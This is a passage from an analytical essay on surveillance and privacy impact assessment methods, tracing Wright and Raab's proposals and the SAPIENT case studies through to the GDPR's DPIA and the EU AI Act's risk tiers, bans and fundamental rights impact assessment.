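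- If both are low, it may accept the risk.

If the workforce is the population and supervisors are the threat, the severity of employees' stress is significant and its likelihood is maximum. The call centre would have to reduce both. It might show supervisors only an average for each team, or turn off the webcams. The guide also tells organisations to consider scrapping a system.

The job losses are a harder case because, even if the assessors keep them on the map, the losses count as only negligible in severity and rank below stress that everyone may get over. That ranking is defensible if the aim is to reduce total harm, but poor if the aim is to protect each person's rights, which is how Wright and Raab justify most of their added principles.

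### Testing the method

To try the guide on real projects, the SAPIENT researchers offered 140 companies a free assessment and received three replies, according to Wright, Friedewald and Gellert in *Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology*. Only one reply, from Mirasys, led to a case study. The other cases were EU-funded research projects, some of which were developing technology to protect privacy rather than new surveillance systems.

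The full guide was about 40 pages long. Among its first readers, members of one project, DEPET, called it "scary" and "confusing", and two companies found it too long and complex. The researchers therefore wrote a ten-page version for small companies and research projects, and used it in all four case studies. Wright and colleagues explain in the guide's second version that they made most of the changes before the case studies began. The case studies therefore provide little evidence about the full scoring method. SAPIENT's *Final Report Summary*, however, mentions three projects rather than four.

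In the short version, participants answer yes-or-no questions and then give each risk one score for severity and one for likelihood. This removes the arithmetic, but harms to small numbers of people are still hard to rate. The lowest severity level describes minor inconvenience and very few people affected, while the highest describes irreversible harm and the whole of society. A lasting illness in one employee matches the highest level for permanence but the lowest for the number of people affected. The short version also has no heading for privacy of thoughts and feelings. Its nearest question asks whether a system seeks to reveal people's "thoughts, beliefs or religious identities", to which a call centre that monitors moods might answer no.

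Wright and colleagues report different difficulties in each case:

- **DEPET:** The team found many questions irrelevant to its work on law enforcement, and some members were uncomfortable putting numbers on risks. The researcher obtained useful comments from outsiders, but some came too late to influence the design.
- **ADDPRIV:** The researcher had to interview people separately, which lost the benefit of discussion. Some of the questions came across as criticism of the technology.
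- **An anonymous project:** Its members said the assessment had alerted them to issues they had missed, such as the need to involve outsiders. One insisted that their product was not a surveillance system at all.
- **Mirasys:** Most of the questionnaire did not apply, because the company processed data on behalf of others and had fewer legal duties.

Everyone in the anonymous project thought the system was very likely to limit people's right to be left alone, but two partners disagreed about how severe that harm would be. The partner with more technical knowledge gave it 1 and the partner responsible for ethics gave it 4. The mean, 2.5, represents neither view and hides their disagreement about whether the intrusion mattered. One participant worried that this kind of voting ignores who has expertise in what. Recording both scores with the reasons for them would be more useful.

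Another partner said that society accepts some serious privacy risks for the sake of security, and that the method had no way to show this. The researchers considered allowing a severity score of zero for such risks. That would be a mistake, because a harm that someone had merely judged worth the benefit would appear not to exist. Their other idea was to rank the risks again after considering solutions, which would leave the original scores visible.

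Most participants preferred to discuss risks and solutions openly rather than score them, and the researchers concluded that the risk map could be less formal. Wright, Friedewald and Gellert still think large surveillance projects need the detailed version, which covers all seven types of privacy and the ethical, legal, social, economic and political effects. They may be right, but none of the four case studies used that version.

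## What the method has to do with risk-based AI regulation

Wright and Raab's article is about privacy, not AI regulation, and neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act of 2024 cites it. Some later rules resemble its proposals, but that does not show that legislators drew on the article. The link is clearer in the authors' later work and in the work of legal scholars who cite their other writing.

### What became of the proposals

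The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 35 kept the name "data protection impact assessment" (DPIA). An organisation must carry out a DPIA before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", for example by systematically monitoring a public area on a large scale.

This addresses about half of Wright and Raab's complaint. In 2017 guidance, the Article 29 Working Party explained that "rights and freedoms" mainly means data protection and privacy but can also include freedom of speech, thought and movement, and freedom from discrimination. An assessor who follows that guidance will cover much of what the added principles cover. But a DPIA is still required only when personal data is involved, so a city whose drone records nobody recognisable need not do one.

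Early practice was narrower than the guidance. Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, found that neither Article 35 nor the regulators' first assessment models gave ethical and social issues enough prominence. One of those models came from the French authority, CNIL, which still called its method a PIA. An organisation could keep the older term and still produce a narrow assessment, so the name mattered less than Wright and Raab feared.

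ISO did not widen its standards much either. Wright and Raab expected a PIA standard in 2015 and noted that the draft mentioned other types of privacy. The finished standard, ISO/IEC 29134, came out in 2017 and defines a PIA as a process concerned with handling personally identifiable information. Wright and Raab also suggested that a future revision of ISO/IEC 29100 could take up their ideas, but the 2024 edition kept the same eleven principles and still covers only personally identifiable information.

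### From privacy assessment to AI assessment

In *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"* (2018), Colin Bennett and Raab compared the privacy rules of the early 2000s with those of fifteen years later. The types of policy instrument had hardly changed, but the reasons people gave for them had shifted towards accountability, risk, ethics and the social value of privacy.

In *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics*, Raab (2020) described the debate on the ethics of AI as "flourishing but confusing", with a rush to define principles and frameworks. He reviewed several of these frameworks, then turned to impact assessments that put ethical and social questions first. The 2014 article had also added principles, but it at least attached them to a procedure that organisations already used.

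Wright co-wrote *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023) with Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues. They examined 181 documents, found 38 that contained an AI impact assessment, and compared the purpose, scope and methods of those assessments. The assessments shared some features, but the field had not agreed on what an assessment should contain or how to carry it out. They concluded that assessments work best as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion, which is close to Wright and Raab's preference for questions over tick boxes. The review compared assessment schemes, so it cannot show whether using one prevents harm.

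Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, developed a separate model that covers human rights, ethics and social effects. It consists of a questionnaire that the organisation completes and a committee of experts. He cites Wright's 2011 framework for assessing the ethics of information technology, which connects their work but does not show that the 2014 article influenced him.

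The model also differs from Wright and Raab's in two ways. Mantelero organises the assessment by setting rather than by technology, because different values matter in different settings. Equal treatment and public participation are central to a smart city, for example, while freedom of choice and avoiding harm may matter more in healthcare. He also made the assessment voluntary, after businesses objected that the compulsory one he had earlier proposed would be too burdensome and complex. Wright and Raab wanted assessments to be compulsory, but their own experience with long handbooks suggests that the objection about complexity had some merit.

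Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment*, cite Raab's 2020 article on the turn from law to ethics and argue for a return to law. They think ethical guidelines vary too much to provide a common standard. They analysed more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries and found that human rights already underpinned the authorities' decisions. This finding is better evidence for Bennett's defence of the regulators than the body scanner, which was a single conspicuous case. Mantelero and Esposito still think data protection law is too limited to deal with AI on its own.

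### The AI Act's tiers and bans

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger their use poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. In US laws on the most advanced AI models, such as California's SB 53, "risk" mainly means catastrophic harm like mass casualties.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans the practice.
- **High risk:** the system may go on sale if it meets requirements on matters such as documentation and human oversight. Examples include software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers.
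- **Limited risk:** the main duty is transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no requirements for the system itself.

The Commission counts nine bans, eight of which have applied since February 2025. Those eight cover harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, using biometric data to sort people by certain sensitive traits, and live biometric identification by police in public places.

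The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed some of its rules, added a ninth ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that produce sexual abuse material involving children, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such content, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to produce such content.

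The ban on inferring emotions covers the call-centre software described earlier almost exactly. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. The ban has an exception for medical or safety purposes, and it protects only people at work or in education. A call centre could use similar software on its customers, though the Act would normally treat it as high-risk.

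The limits on live biometric identification fall short of a full ban. They apply only to law enforcement, so other rules, such as the GDPR, cover a shop that scans its customers' faces. Police may still use the technology in listed cases, including a foreseeable terrorist threat and, according to *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, the search for a suspect in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

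### Who must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as power and water, are exempt from the FRIA.

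Suppose a council wants to use AI to decide which benefit claims its staff should investigate. Its assessment has to include six things:

1. how the council will use the system in handling claims;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which people and groups the system is likely to affect, such as disabled claimants;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, such as a wrongly delayed payment;
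5. how staff will oversee the system;
6. what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain.

The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change. If a DPIA already covers part of the assessment, the FRIA adds to that DPIA.

Wright and Raab would probably welcome the reference to groups, which they neglected in their own table of harms. But none of the six items covers effects on society as a whole or requires the council to consult claimants. The article also leaves the choice of rights largely to the assessor. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights identified in the Act and argue that the list is incomplete.

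Nobody has to do a FRIA yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

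Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If a bank is already using a credit-scoring system when the rules begin, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for organisations willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. That trial would be more useful than the SAPIENT project's, because the volunteers will be organisations that have to do the assessment.

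### The added principles beside the Act

Six of Wright and Raab's nine added principles have at least a partial counterpart in the Act.

| Added principle | Closest rule in the AI Act | An intrusion the rule does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Dignity | Ban on making intimate images without consent | A body scanner that uses no AI |
| 13. Being let alone | None | Repeated sales calls |
| 14. Anonymity | Ban on indiscriminate collection of face images; limits on live identification by police | Working out who wrote an anonymous post |
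| 15. Autonomy | Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | Reading customers' moods in a shop |
| 16. Individuality | Bans on social scoring and some kinds of profiling | Most profiling for advertising |
| 17. Meeting without surveillance | Limits on live identification by police | Ordinary CCTV outside a meeting |
| 18. Confidential communications | None | An agency reading people's email |
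| 19. Travelling untracked | Limits on live identification by police | Following someone through their phone |
| 20. No penalty for using privacy rights | None | A higher price for a customer who refuses tracking |

Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the AI Act leaves personal data, privacy and confidential communications to existing EU law, which already restricts phone tracking and reading people's email. An intrusion that the Act doesn't address may therefore still be illegal.

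The larger difference is what triggers the rules. Data protection law applies when an organisation handles personal data, and the AI Act applies when it uses AI. Wright and Raab wanted the intrusion itself to be the trigger. A body scanner, for example, intrudes on the passenger whether or not it uses AI.

Some of the new rules also keep the old limit to personal data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and biometric data as a kind of personal data. The shop described earlier, whose sensors gauge customers' moods without recording who they are, could argue that it handles no personal data and that its sensors are therefore not high-risk. Even if it lost that argument, it would not need to do a FRIA, because it is a private business that provides no public service. It could still use the questions about thoughts and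 feelings in Wright and Raab's table.

### Whether a right can be a quantity of risk

The GDPR and the AI Act both combine rights with risk, which is contentious. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, in *A Risk to a Right?* (2016), questioned whether a "risk to a right" can sensibly be assessed. A risk assessor normally estimates how likely an event is and how bad it would be, then reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A court hearing a complaint about a right asks whether somebody interfered with it and whether they had sufficient justification.

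Suppose the police use face recognition to identify 1,000 people on a peaceful march. An assessor can estimate how many of them will lose a job as a result or stay away from the next march. But the interference with their anonymity is certain, because the police have already identified all 1,000. Even if the assessor rates its severity as "low", they still have to ask whether the law allows it, whether the police need it and whether something less intrusive would work.

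Defenders of the risk-based approach reply that regulators and companies cannot examine everything equally closely, so they should focus on the most serious cases. The Article 29 Working Party accepted this argument in a 2014 statement. It said an organisation's duties to document and assess its work could vary with the risk, but people's rights over their data had to stay the same however low the risk was.

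That division is sensible because risk determines how much scrutiny a project gets, while rights determine what is permissible. The FRIA follows only the first half. It requires the council to describe the risks of harm to claimants, but not to say why it needs the system or whether a less intrusive one would do. A DPIA is better here because the GDPR requires the organisation to assess whether its processing is necessary and proportionate.

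Recent methods at least avoid some of the arithmetic that caused trouble in the SAPIENT guide. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, which the Commission published with a notice that it is not official guidance. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports that assessors choose one of four levels for likelihood and for severity, separately for each right. They use no numbers and do not average across rights, so a small effect on one right cannot hide a large effect on another. Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026) describes free software from Catalonia's data protection authority that also keeps the rights separate, rating four indicators of risk for each.

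However, separate ratings do not resolve the deeper objection. The person assessing the march could rate anonymity on its own and still never ask whether the police were justified in identifying anyone.

Wright and Raab take a position between the two sides. They word most of their added principles as rights but illustrate each one with a risk or harm, and they hope that impact assessment will replace the "merely casual use" of the word "risk" with more careful use. The two sides also had personal ties, since Gellert worked with Wright on testing the surveillance impact assessment. The objection applies less to the 2014 article than to that later method, because the article produces no score. But Wright and Raab do not tell the assessor how to decide whether an interference is justified, and they leave disputes about that to the courts.

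### Who has to prove what

Wright and Raab's most useful contribution to this dispute is asking whether to presume a surveillance system safe or dangerous, a question Raab first raised in 2005. They think an impact assessment may presume danger, while laws and lawsuits may presume safety.

Whether the AI Act presumes a system to be dangerous or safe depends on its tier. A company cannot escape most of the bans by showing that its product is harmless. The new ban on intimate images is a partial exception, because good safeguards can keep a general image generator on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must document that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, which comes close to presuming danger. However, providers mostly check their own compliance, and among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can require a check by an outside body. The Act presumes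 that everything in the lowest tier is safe.

The FRIA puts a lighter burden on the organisation that uses the system. A bank must assess its credit-scoring software and notify the authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval or to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The GDPR is stricter, because Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the regulator before processing the data if a DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce.

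*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so a member state could demand closer scrutiny before those bodies use an AI system. On that reading, a government could require its own agencies to show that a surveillance system is necessary and safe before switching it on. The argument would not extend to the companies that supply the systems, because the Act sets uniform rules for them across the EU.
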